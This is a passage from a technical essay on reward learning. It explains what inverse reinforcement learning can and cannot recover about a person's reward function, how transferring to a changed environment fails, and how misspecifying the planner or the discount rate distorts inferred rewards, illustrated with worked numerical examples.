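"Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy and a maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy each determine the reward function up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

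For some purposes, this information is all a helper needs. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by S′-redistribution, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. The two noisy planners leave no other ambiguity about the reward function. So if the person chooses as one of these planners does, and the helper acts in the same environment with the same discount rate, the learned reward function ranks every policy correctly.

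Skalse and Abate also wanted to measure how much ambiguity a data source leaves. Simply subtracting one reward function from another is misleading, because R and 100R may be far apart although they rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together and rank them in opposite orders. They therefore remove from each reward function whatever shaping and redistribution could change, rescale what is left to a standard length, and then measure the distance. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, relative to the range of values at stake, and vice versa.

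With either noisy planner, any two reward functions that the observer can't tell apart are at distance zero. With a perfect chooser, the distance can be greater than zero, and Skalse and Abate expect it can typically be large. A reward function and its negative are as far apart as possible, unless the person is indifferent among all policies.

These results concern the whole policy, but observers usually see only the journeys a person makes. This matters little for noisy choosers, who eventually try every action and so reveal their policy in every state they can reach. A perfect chooser never shows what they would do in states they avoid, so the reward function can vary much more freely there, provided it doesn't make going there the better choice.

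### Comparing one evening with another

A person can also be a source of data without acting, by judging what others do. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained machines in this way, by showing people pairs of short episodes and asking which was better. Skalse and colleagues model the judge as someone who adds up the discounted rewards in each episode to get a total G, and who then prefers episode 2 to episode 1 with probability

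exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

Such a judge confuses episodes of similar value but rarely gets an obvious case wrong. If we can ask about fragments of any length, including an empty fragment with no transitions, the judge's answers determine the reward function completely, except for transitions that cannot occur. The empty fragment has a total reward of 0, so the odds that the judge prefers a single transition to it give that transition's reward. For example, if a judge with β = 1 prefers a visit to the bakery to the empty fragment 88% of the time, the visit has a reward of ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

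This is the strongest positive result in the paper, but it requires the judge to make difficult comparisons. Few people could say how much better arriving at a bakery is than nothing happening. The result also depends on unlimited data and on errors that follow the formula exactly, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the judge compares only complete episodes, each running from a starting state onwards, the comparisons cannot rule out potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, or arbitrary rewards for transitions that nobody can reach.

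Surprisingly, a judge who never makes a mistake is less informative. Their answers put episodes in order but do not indicate how far apart they are. How much the order reveals depends on the environment, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of each extreme:

- In one, there is a single state with two actions, worth 1 and 1.9, and the discount rate is 0.9. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. A judge who reports this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards, and only the unit of measurement remains open.
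- In the other, one transition has a positive reward and every later step has a reward of zero. Every comparison comes out the same whether the positive reward is 1 or 1,000.

In any environment, perfect comparisons of fragments determine the rewards of possible transitions at least up to what Skalse and colleagues call a zero-preserving monotonic transformation. This is any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zeros at zero. Such a change can alter the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Ana ranks finding a bakery open above an ordinary step at home, worth 1, and the step at home above finding the bakery closed, worth 0. If the bakery has a 40% chance of being open, a reward of 2 for finding it open makes the gamble worth 0.8 on average, less than the sure 1 at home. A reward of 3 also fits her ranking but makes the gamble worth 1.2. Comparisons between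 gambles would distinguish the two rewards, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility implies. Amin and Singh's experimenter relied on such choices.

| What the observer sees | What remains open | Enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution | Yes |
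| The exact total reward of every complete episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starts; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Comparisons of gambles over complete episodes | The same, and the unit of measurement | Yes |
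| Perfect comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions and the unit of measurement at least; in some environments, any monotonic change that keeps zeros at zero | Not always |
| Perfect comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starts, unreachable transitions and the unit of measurement at least; nobody has worked out the exact set | Not always |

Some pairs of data sources are incomparable, meaning that each resolves an ambiguity the other doesn't. An observer who knew the long-run value of every action could rule out shaping but not redistribution. Someone who knew the total reward of each evening could rule out redistribution, because the evenings when the bakery was shut would have their own totals, but they couldn't rule out every kind of shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either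 source alone. But they found that most sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, and they expected data from several environments to help more.

### When the surroundings change

So most of the ambiguity makes no difference to planning in the same environment. But people often want a reward function because the environment will change, and when it does, the results are much worse.

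Suppose the bakery with uncertain hours starts to open on 81% of evenings instead of 80%. Under Ana's true rewards, heading there is now worth 10.81, and she should still go. But the observer knows only that 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.8, and x = −34.2 and y = 145.8 also satisfy this equation. With those rewards and the new hours, the expected reward is 0.81 × (−34.2) + 0.19 × 145.8 = 0, so the bakery route is worth 9. A machine that had learned those rewards would send her straight home.

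Skalse and colleagues proved that this is always possible. For every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, however slightly, we can find a reward function that fits the old data perfectly and gives that action any expected reward we choose in the new environment. The proof uses two equations for each such action, one setting its expected reward under the old probabilities and the other under the new ones. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The theorem covers perfect, Boltzmann-rational and MCE choosers, because S′-redistribution of the reward never changes a policy calculated from long-run values.

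This is a worst case, and for small changes only extreme reward functions are misleading. An algorithm that chose the smallest rewards consistent with the data would arrive at about x = 2.1 and y = 0.5 and give Ana good advice under either set of opening hours. But the good advice would depend on choosing the smallest rewards, which the data do not justify. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible, which is weaker than saying that transfer will fail.

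One could escape the theorem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on the result, which rules out S′-redistribution. This standard simplification loses nothing for a designer writing down a task, who can always add extra states to represent the results. But an observer who assumes it when inferring someone's reward function is making a substantive claim about that person. For Ana, it would mean that setting out for the bakery is worth the same to her whether she gets bread or finds the door locked.

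Potential shaping causes less trouble because it leaves optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. It can still mislead in two ways. The first involves states that were not in the original environment. By setting the value of Ana's home to 0, the economist in effect subtracted 1 from all her rewards. This is potential shaping and is harmless in itself. The error came after the roadworks, when the new stretch of street should have been worth −1 on the shifted scale instead of 0.

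The discount rate also matters, because it appears in the shaping term. If a helper plans with a discount rate of 0.5 where Ana's is 0.9, the bakery route is still better under her original rewards, worth 3 against 2 for the straight walk. Under the shaped rewards, on which she dislikes the queue and enjoys bringing bread home (k = −0.7 and c = 4), the bakery route is worth −0.7 + 0.5 × (4 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.8, so the straight walk, still worth 2, looks better. The helper would therefore choose different routes under the two reward functions, even though both fitted the same evenings perfectly.

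### The planner as an assumption

In all the results about policies, the data source is what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, and the observer knows which planner it is. So Skalse and colleagues do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. The table lists what is still undetermined when the observer knows the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann said behaviour cannot reveal.

The same framework covers the planners of the 2018 argument. The indifferent planner returns the same policy whatever the reward function, so its invariance partition puts all reward functions in one group, and no data source could be more ambiguous. The greedy planner's partition groups reward functions by which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. An observer who knew that a person had either planner could work out exactly which reward functions the person's behaviour left possible, just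 as for a Boltzmann-rational person.

The reversed planner does the opposite of what a Boltzmann-rational planner would do. If two reward functions differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so do their negatives, so both planners sort reward functions into the same groups and are equally informative by any measure of ambiguity. They differ only in which group they match with a given policy. If Ana is at the bakery on 73 evenings in 100, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 concludes that D = 1, while one who assumes the reversed planner concludes with equal precision that D = −1 and would try to help her by keeping her away from the bakery.

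It also matters which part of the planner is unknown. Ana's frequencies determine only the product βD, which is 1. If the observer knows that β is positive but not how large it is, D could be any positive number. Only the scale of D is then unknown, and a helper acting in the same environment would make the same choices for her whatever the scale. If the observer doesn't know the sign of β either, D could be any number except zero, and the helper cannot tell whether the bakery is the best route home or the worst. Even with unlimited data, a complete policy and an exact formula for the noise, the observer cannot determine that sign. Skalse and colleagues, like the economists, assume it.

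## Narrowing the set of possible rewards, or choosing within it

Even if the observer knows the planner, including the sign of β, many reward functions fit a person's behaviour, because potential shaping leaves one free number for every state. The observer can look for more varied data to determine those numbers, or keep every reward function that fits and make a choice that does tolerably well under all of them.

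### Two people who want the same things

Cao and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy model and write λ, the weight a person gives to the entropy (randomness) of their choices, for the 1/β of the earlier formulas. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(S′)]

is the only reward function that produces the policy π and gives each state s the long-run value v(s). The observer can calculate the first term from the policy but has no way to find v. Each choice combines what the person gets now with where it takes them next, and one policy doesn't separate the two. Someone who discounts the future at a different rate, or whose actions lead elsewhere, combines them in different proportions.

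Suppose the television watcher is either rested or tired each evening. Television leaves them tired the next evening, and an early night leaves them rested. Let t be how much more television is worth tonight than going to bed, and b how much more an evening is worth when they are rested. They have the same options in both states, so being rested is worth exactly b more in the long run. With λ = 1, the log odds of watching television are therefore t − γb.

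A person with a discount rate of 0.9 watches on 31% of evenings, whether rested or tired. This gives t − 0.9b = ln(0.31/0.69) = −0.8. The values t = 1 and b = 2 fit, but so do t = −0.8 and b = 0, which describe someone who finds television tedious and doesn't mind being tired. A second person with the same rewards but a discount rate of 0.5 watches on 50% of evenings, which gives t − 0.5b = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4b = 0.8, so b = 2 and t = 1.

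A change in the dynamics can also determine b and t. Suppose the first person has a new baby, and an early night now leaves them rested only half the time. The log odds become t − 0.45b, and they watch on about 52% of evenings. Combining this equation with the one from before the baby again gives b = 2 and t = 1, this time using only one person's choices.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for what they call value-distinguishing pairs. Two decision problems with discount rates γ and γ̃ are value-distinguishing if the equation

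w(s) − γE[w(S′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S′)] for every state s and action a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Here E averages over the first problem's transitions and Ẽ over the second's. If two people with the same reward function face such a pair, then either no reward function fits both policies, or exactly one does, up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping: no potential in one problem and potential in the other, apart from trivial ones, may change the reward function in the same way. For the two television watchers, a constant potential of 5 for the first person and of 1 for the second both subtract 0.5 from every reward, and that is the kind of coincidence the condition permits.

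Amin and Singh's experimenter needed many environments and could recover rewards only up to their unit of measurement. Cao and colleagues need just two problems, and they can also recover the unit because they assume that the observer knows λ.

### The rank condition

It is hard to check a definition that refers to every possible w and w̃, and Cao and colleagues did not check it in their own experiments. Paul Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. They write the formula for R once for each person and set the two equal. This gives one linear equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the long-run values of the states for each person. For the two television watchers the coefficients, up to a sign that makes no difference, are:

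| | First person, rested | First person, tired | Second person, rested | Second person, tired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television when rested | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Television when tired | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bed when rested | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bed when tired | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The rank of this matrix is the number of rows that carry independent information. The first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two, so the rank is 3. Rolland and colleagues prove that, with n states, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, which is 3 here. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change anyone's choices.

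The redundant row lets the observer test the assumptions. Suppose the second person watched on 50% of rested evenings and 70% of tired ones, while the first still watched on 31% of both. Then no shared reward function would fit, so either the two people want different things or at least one of them doesn't follow the assumed planner.

If only the discount rates differ, the condition is simpler. The matrices that record how one action's transition probabilities differ from another's must have a combined rank of n − 1, so people's actions must have enough influence on where they end up. Suppose street noise decides whether the television watcher sleeps well, whatever time they go to bed. Then the log odds of watching are t at any discount rate, and no record can reveal b. Rolland and colleagues prove that if an environment has an exogenous variable, one that develops by itself, such as the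 weather or the stock market, an observer cannot identify the reward function, however many people they observe.

This matters only if the exogenous variable later comes under someone's control, for instance if a helper could buy the television watcher earplugs. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a condition for predicting behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward function. The condition holds when observing a person in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. In a simulated grid with wind blowing in different directions, they never recovered the reward function. But after they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, observing a fifth did not narrow the set further, and the rewards they had learned gave the right policy under new wind.

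Extra assumptions about the reward can also help. Rolland and colleagues studied a standard 400-state model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, capital and investment, they recovered the three weights exactly.

These experiments are clean because the simulated experts followed the entropy formula exactly. With real data, the matrix may pass the rank test and still be of little use. If the two television watchers had discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the rank would still be 3, but b would be the difference in log odds divided by 0.01. An error of 0.02 in that difference would change b by 2, which is as large as its true value.

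The observer also has to know the discount rates. Rawat and Rust report in a footnote that Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that an observer can identify both the rewards and the discount factors from experts with different planning horizons. That result must depend on conditions that the television example doesn't meet. If the second watcher's discount rate could be 0.1, then t = 0.1 and b = 1 would also fit both records. More people wouldn't help, because each adds one equation and one unknown discount rate.

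### One person with a deadline

A single person can provide the necessary variation if they are working towards a known end date. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied this case when each action's outcome is certain, the reward function stays the same over time, and nothing after the end date has value. Cao and colleagues extended their result to uncertain outcomes and a known final reward.

A ferry pilot must cross every day between a north port and a south port, and can take either of two routes. Adding 9 to the reward for each day that starts in the north and subtracting 10 for each day that starts in the south would not affect any of the pilot's decisions. The pilot has no control over the alternation, and with a discount rate of 0.9, the next day's loss of 10 is discounted to 9 and cancels each gain of 9. So the observer can never find out which port the pilot prefers.

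Now suppose the pilot can also stay in port for a day. On the last day, the choice between staying and crossing depends only on the immediate reward of each. On the day before, it also depends on where the pilot would like to spend the last day. By comparing just these two days, an observer can separate the immediate reward from the preference for a port. More generally, when outcomes are certain, Cao and colleagues require that the person can reach every state from the start, and can return to the start by loops whose lengths have no common factor greater than one. Staying put is a loop of length one, so having that option always satisfies the second requirement.

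If rewards depend only on the state, one person without a deadline may be enough. The condition on the transition probabilities is then the same as for two discount rates. But the assumption can be badly wrong without the observer noticing. For the first television watcher, the assumption means t = 0, which gives b = 0.89 instead of 2 and fits their record perfectly. Only the second person's record would expose the error, since watching half the time with t = 0 would imply b = 0, not 0.89.

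### Choosing a reward by its worst case

Further data may not exist, and the assumptions that would replace them may be too strong. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues therefore study the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most algorithms pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward function. These algorithms don't estimate how much harm a wrong choice could do.

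Skalse and colleagues had a test for whether the ambiguity matters, which is that every reward function in the set must give the same result for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli object that the test is often difficult to apply, and that it gives the same answer whether the results differ slightly or enormously. They measure the difference instead. An application consists of a set X of possible outputs and a loss L(R, x), which is the cost of choosing x when R is the true reward function. If the application is planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. If ℛ is the feasible set, their robust choice is the x that minimises

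max over R in ℛ of L(R, x).

They call the loss that remains in this worst case the uninformativeness of the data for the application.

Suppose only the first television watcher's record is available and b is between 0 and 4. The feasible set is then the line t = 0.9b − 0.8. If the application is to estimate b, the robust answer is 2, which is wrong by at most 2, while an arbitrary choice from the set could be wrong by 4. Lazzati and Metelli show that, for estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another, the robust answer is always the midpoint of the possible values, and the uninformativeness is half the width of their range.

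Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds that midpoint from three kinds of data: demonstrations, comparisons of single episodes, and comparisons of whole policies. The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, its error is at most the uninformativeness plus a small ε, and its estimate of the uninformativeness is accurate to within ε. The data required grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the length of the task, and 1/ε. The theorem requires at least one reward function that satisfies all the constraints with some slack. This excludes demonstrators assumed to be perfect, because there is no slack when no policy can do better than the demonstrator's.

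Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a three-lane road on which an agent called Alice passes balls, squares and triangles, worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The algorithm has to estimate how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm answered 0.20, the midpoint, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the set could have been off by as much as 1.64. In this example the range is more useful than the estimate, because it includes zero and so shows that the feedback doesn't settle which way Alice would rather steer.

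When the task is to output a single reward function, the robust choice is the centre of the feasible set, meaning the point whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli note that this centre may lie outside the set, in which case the data have already ruled it out.

### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that more varied observation would not remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational people are. The rank condition doesn't refute them. Its matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount rates, and the planner comes in elsewhere, in the formula that turns choice frequencies into rewards. With another planner, the same frequencies lead to different rewards. Here is what an observer would conclude from the two people who watch on 31% and 50% of evenings:

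| Planner assumed for both people | t | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum causal entropy, λ = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum causal entropy, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| λ = 1, with all future value multiplied by 0.3 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Reversed, λ = 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Indifferent | Anything | Anything |

Each of the first four planners gives a unique answer, and all five fit both records. More discount rates would not distinguish them. An offer to lock the television a day ahead would reveal the present bias in the third row, but no change of environment would distinguish the first row from the fourth.

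The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour still holds when a person is observed in several environments, because these can be treated as separate parts of one larger environment, and the person's complete policy covers all of them. Observing the person in more environments therefore does not help identify their reward function unless some assumption about the planner links their behaviour in one environment to their behaviour in another.

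The observer can assume much less than the entropy formula. Suppose both people discount the future at the rates given, watch television more often the better it is compared with bed, and watch exactly half the time when the two are equally good. Then the second person's 50% implies t = 0.5b, and the first person's 31% implies t < 0.9b. Both can hold only if b is positive, so the observer recovers the reward function up to its unit of measurement without knowing λ or the shape of the noise. If the second person had watched on 60% of evenings, the observer would have learned only that t lies between 0.5b and 0.9b, which is still useful.

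This assumption excludes the reversed planner, the indifferent planner and anyone with a present bias, who would watch half the time when bed was clearly better. It makes the rank condition useful again by treating people's errors as random, which Armstrong and Mindermann considered too strong an assumption. Rolland and colleagues concede that people don't follow the entropy model. Their results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy, but they leave open whether any such replacement describes real behaviour better.

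Worst-case choice becomes very cautious when the planner is unknown. If the planner may be either the ordinary or the reversed one, the feasible set consists of (t, b) = (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Its centre is (0, 0), so the robust conclusion is that these people want nothing. If the planner may be any function, the feasible set contains every reward function. The uninformativeness of a person's behaviour for planning is then the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann's second theorem applies directly to this quantity, so the robust helper again tosses a coin.

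Lazzati and Metelli allow for imperfect people without specifying how they err. One kind of feedback in their framework is that a person's regret, the amount by which their policy falls short of the best one, is at most m. The feasible set then contains every reward function for which this is true. With m = 0 the person is assumed to be perfect, and with m as large as the greatest possible regret, every reward function is feasible again. Values in between rule out some of the absurd explanations.

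But a margin limits only the size of a person's loss, and an absurd explanation can imply a small one. For someone who watches television every night, the anti-rational explanation implied a loss of 0.12 an evening, and the present-biased one, which many people would recognise in themselves, a loss of 0.51. A margin of 0.2 would keep the first and exclude the second. Raising the margin to 0.6 would let the present-biased explanation back in, but it would also keep the anti-rational one.

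## What happens when the assumed planner is wrong

A margin on regret leaves the planner unspecified but allows a wide range of possible rewards. Most people who build IRL systems instead commit to one planner, knowing that no human quite follows it. Shah defended this choice in a note to one of the essays in his series. He wrote that a hand-written model of human bias would be incomplete and inaccurate, but it would be better than assuming that people choose optimally, and programmers could improve it as they noticed its failures.

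The essay Shah was introducing warned about this plan. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Fitting a correct model to more data leads to the right parameters, but the best-fitting parameters of a misspecified model only suit the situations in the data and may be far from anything true. Steinhardt and Owain Evans, who had built models of biased agents, applied this to IRL in the essay, which they published in February 2017, some months before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. Shah reposted it in November 2018.

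### More evenings, more confidence

Suppose the present-biased account of the television watcher is true. Television is worth 0.3, a good night's sleep is worth 0.9, and the person multiplies everything in the future by 0.3 on top of the ordinary discount factor of 0.9. An analyst knows what television is worth but assumes a rational planner, who would apply only the ordinary discount. Since the person watches, the analyst concludes that 0.9b is less than 0.3, where b is the value of sleep, so sleep is worth less than about 0.33.

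If the person instead chooses noisily, with β = 10, the log odds of watching are 10 × (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.57, so they watch on 64% of evenings. A rational person with the same β would watch that often if sleep were worth 0.27. After 100 evenings the analyst will estimate b at about 0.27, give or take 0.05. After 10,000 evenings the estimate will still be about 0.27, but the margin will be 0.005. The analyst's model fits the record perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from the record that the true value is 0.9.

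Different data would give a different wrong answer. If the person chose a day ahead between television and an early night, they would pick the early night about 80% of the time, because the present bias now shrinks the value of both options. An analyst who had only these choices and used the same rational model would conclude that b is 0.50. Steinhardt compares this kind of error to fitting a straight line to a curve. The slope of the line depends on which part of the curve the data come from, however many points there are.

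### Other ways to be wrong about a person

An analyst can misjudge other things besides a person's irrationality. Steinhardt and Evans discuss mistakes about a person's possible actions, information and long-term plans. An analyst who thinks someone could have done something that was in fact impossible may conclude that they strongly disliked the idea. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that some errors about which options a person had are catastrophic for the inferred reward. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk.

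Steinhardt and Evans used the example of a procrastinator to show how an error develops over time. The person has nine days to write a paper. Writing lowers the person's utility by 1, finishing brings a reward R, and finishing later brings very slightly less. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. The procrastinator cares about the paper but writes it on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference algorithms on this sequence of actions. One assumed that the person acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting.

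After the person had waited six days, the algorithm that assumed optimal planning put nearly all its probability on R being less than 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the effort. The algorithm that allowed for impatience never did. When the person finally wrote the paper, the first algorithm's estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because an optimal planner could produce that sequence only with a lot of noise. The person is invented, but the calculation shows how an analyst can go from confidently wrong to ignorant as evidence comes in.

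Long plans cause a subtler difficulty. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An analyst who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. One who understands the goal could get all 100 right, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring the score below 99. So analysts who choose between models by predictive accuracy may reject a slightly flawed version of the right explanation in favor of a badly wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to expect that in real life the details of how someone studies or saves would reveal the goal. But they noted that people had similarly expected grammar to help predict text, and models that treated a sentence as a chain of words had predicted it better than models that used grammar.

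### Can an analyst notice the mistake?

Steinhardt proposed judging a model by its predictions across many situations, including ones unlike the data. That would work for the television watcher, because the rational model with b = 0.27 implies that the person will usually choose television a day ahead, but they usually choose bed. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay argued that an AI good enough at science to learn human values would, like any scientist, keep trying other models until one fit.

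This answers the straight-line example, but Steinhardt and Evans also raised a problem they considered more profound. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many situations, so an AI that judged theories by how well they predict behaviour would find nothing wrong with it. Steinhardt and Evans concluded that standard IRL algorithms would not infer a person's true values even from endless random hypothetical scenarios. They say that people judge what Bob values using their experience of addiction and their insight into what others want, which is hard to write down as an assumption in a model. Armstrong would call such an assumption normative.

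### Which errors the standard models survive

Some misspecification, then, leaves traces that an analyst could find with the right data, and some leaves none. In either case it would help to know how much damage a given error does. Skalse and Abate turned this into a mathematical question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the planner the analyst assumes and g the one the person uses. The person's true reward function is R\*, so the analyst observes the policy g(R\*). The analyst then looks for a reward function that would explain this policy under f, and settles on some R̂ with

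f(R̂) = g(R\*).

The assumed planner f is robust to misspecification with g if every R̂ the analyst could arrive at in this way is close enough to R\*. To exclude odd cases, Skalse and Abate also require that the analyst get a close enough answer when f is correct, and that f be able to account for any policy that g produces. Under the stricter of their two standards of closeness, R̂ and R\* must rank all policies in the same order. Under the looser one, R̂ and R\* only have to agree on which policies are best.

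An analyst who assumes that a person always chooses perfectly has no protection under either standard, because the analyst will interpret every mistake the person makes as a preference.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality works much better. Under the looser standard, an analyst who assumes it gets the right answer exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often in every state. Boltzmann-rational people choose better actions more often, so the analyst always concludes that the most common action in each state is the best. The size and pattern of the person's errors don't otherwise matter.

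This may or may not be enough for a person with systematic biases. Someone with a milder present bias, a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.3, would value the early night at 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, more than television's 0.3, and would go to bed early on most evenings. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann rationality would still give them the right advice. But the person with a factor of 0.3 watches television on 64% of evenings, so the same analyst would wrongly advise them to watch. The analyst can correct mistakes a person makes occasionally, but not a mistake they make most of the time.

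Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β. β may differ between reward functions, but it must be the same in every state, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person who is careful at work and careless at home.

| Assumed planner | Errors it survives if only the best policies must be right | Errors it survives if the whole order must be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
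| Perfect chooser | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The tolerable errors of the entropy model are harder to describe because a person who fits the model may choose an inferior action more often than any other if it leads to places with more options.

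None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities, even under the looser standard. The result for discount rates surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to determine afterwards which rate a person was using. But they were unsure how serious the problem was. Their test allowed no error in the ranking, and they wrote that if the assumed values were nearly right, the learned reward would presumably rank policies much as the true one does.

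### How far off the answer can be

Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nothing guarantees this presumption. They replaced the yes-or-no test with their distance between reward functions, which ignores potential shaping, S′-redistribution and scale. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two rescaled functions. It is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function under which all policies are equally good is at distance 0.5 from any that distinguishes between policies. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and a right angle gives about 0.71.

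For the television watcher, the analyst's reward is 0.057 higher for television than for sleep, while the true reward is 0.51 higher for sleep. Because these are the only two options and the rewards rank them in opposite orders, the distance between the two rewards is 1, the largest possible.

An assumed planner is now ε-robust to an error if the reward the analyst infers is never further than ε from the true one. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann and entropy models are ε-robust to an error if and only if the person behaves exactly as the assumed planner would for some reward within ε of the true one. The error must therefore look like a small change in what the person wants. The television watcher's present bias looks like a fall in the worth of sleep from 0.9 to 0.27, which is not small.

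Their results on parameters are more alarming. If potential shaping doesn't affect a planner's choices, as with all the standard planners, then assuming the wrong discount rate rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward's error is below 0.5, however close the assumed rate is to the true one. The only exception is a world where actions don't affect what happens next. Similarly, if S′-redistribution doesn't affect the planner's choices, assuming the wrong transition probabilities rules out any such guarantee.

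Ana's walk home shows how an error of 0.01 can do this. Her true discount rate is 0.9, and she goes by the bakery on 73% of evenings, which with β = 1 puts that route ahead by 1. Suppose an analyst assumes a rate of 0.89. One reward function that fits the record under this assumption gives 180 for reaching the bakery, −199 for coming home from it and 1 for everything else:

180 + 0.89 × (−199) − 1 − 0.89 = 1.

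At Ana's real discount rate, the same rewards give

180 + 0.9 × (−199) − 1 − 0.9 = −1.

A helper who learned these rewards and then planned at the correct rate would send her straight home. The large rewards almost cancel at 0.89, but they no longer do after the small change in the rate. Rewards this large are consistent with the record because potential shaping can add any amount on arrival and subtract it on departure.

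No sensible algorithm would pick these rewards. The error in the bakery's lead is 0.01 times the difference between the reward for coming home from the bakery and the reward for a later step at home, so if those two differ by less than 10, the lead changes by less than 0.1. The theorem shows only that the data allow such a bad outcome, since one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might remove the bad pairs. It is hard to make sure that the restriction doesn't also remove the true reward function. Their earlier paper has an extreme example of a restriction that works. If only one transition carries any reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so getting it wrong does no harm.

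Real errors will often be much larger than 0.01, however, since estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely. If the analyst assumed a rate of 0.5 for Ana, the learned reward would make coming home from the bakery worth 3 less than a later step at home, and the helper would send her the wrong way.

Skalse and Abate also ask what happens if the observed policy is slightly off for any reason, even just a shortage of data. If the planner is continuous, meaning that its choices change gradually as rewards change, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be any closer to the true one than the maximum distance of 1. For example, with β = 1, Ana goes by the bakery on 50.25% of evenings if that route is ahead by 0.01, and on 49.75% if it is behind by 0.01. These two cases rank her options in opposite orders, but an observer would need about 40,000 evenings to tell them apart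 with any confidence.

This theorem is less troubling than the one about discount rates, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses very little from bad advice. Ana would be 0.01 worse off. The distance doesn't reflect this, because it rescales every reward function to the same length before comparing them.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same question. They also construct hypothetical people whose choices differ only slightly from the assumed model but lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they put more weight on a theorem that bounds the error under an assumption called strong log-concavity.

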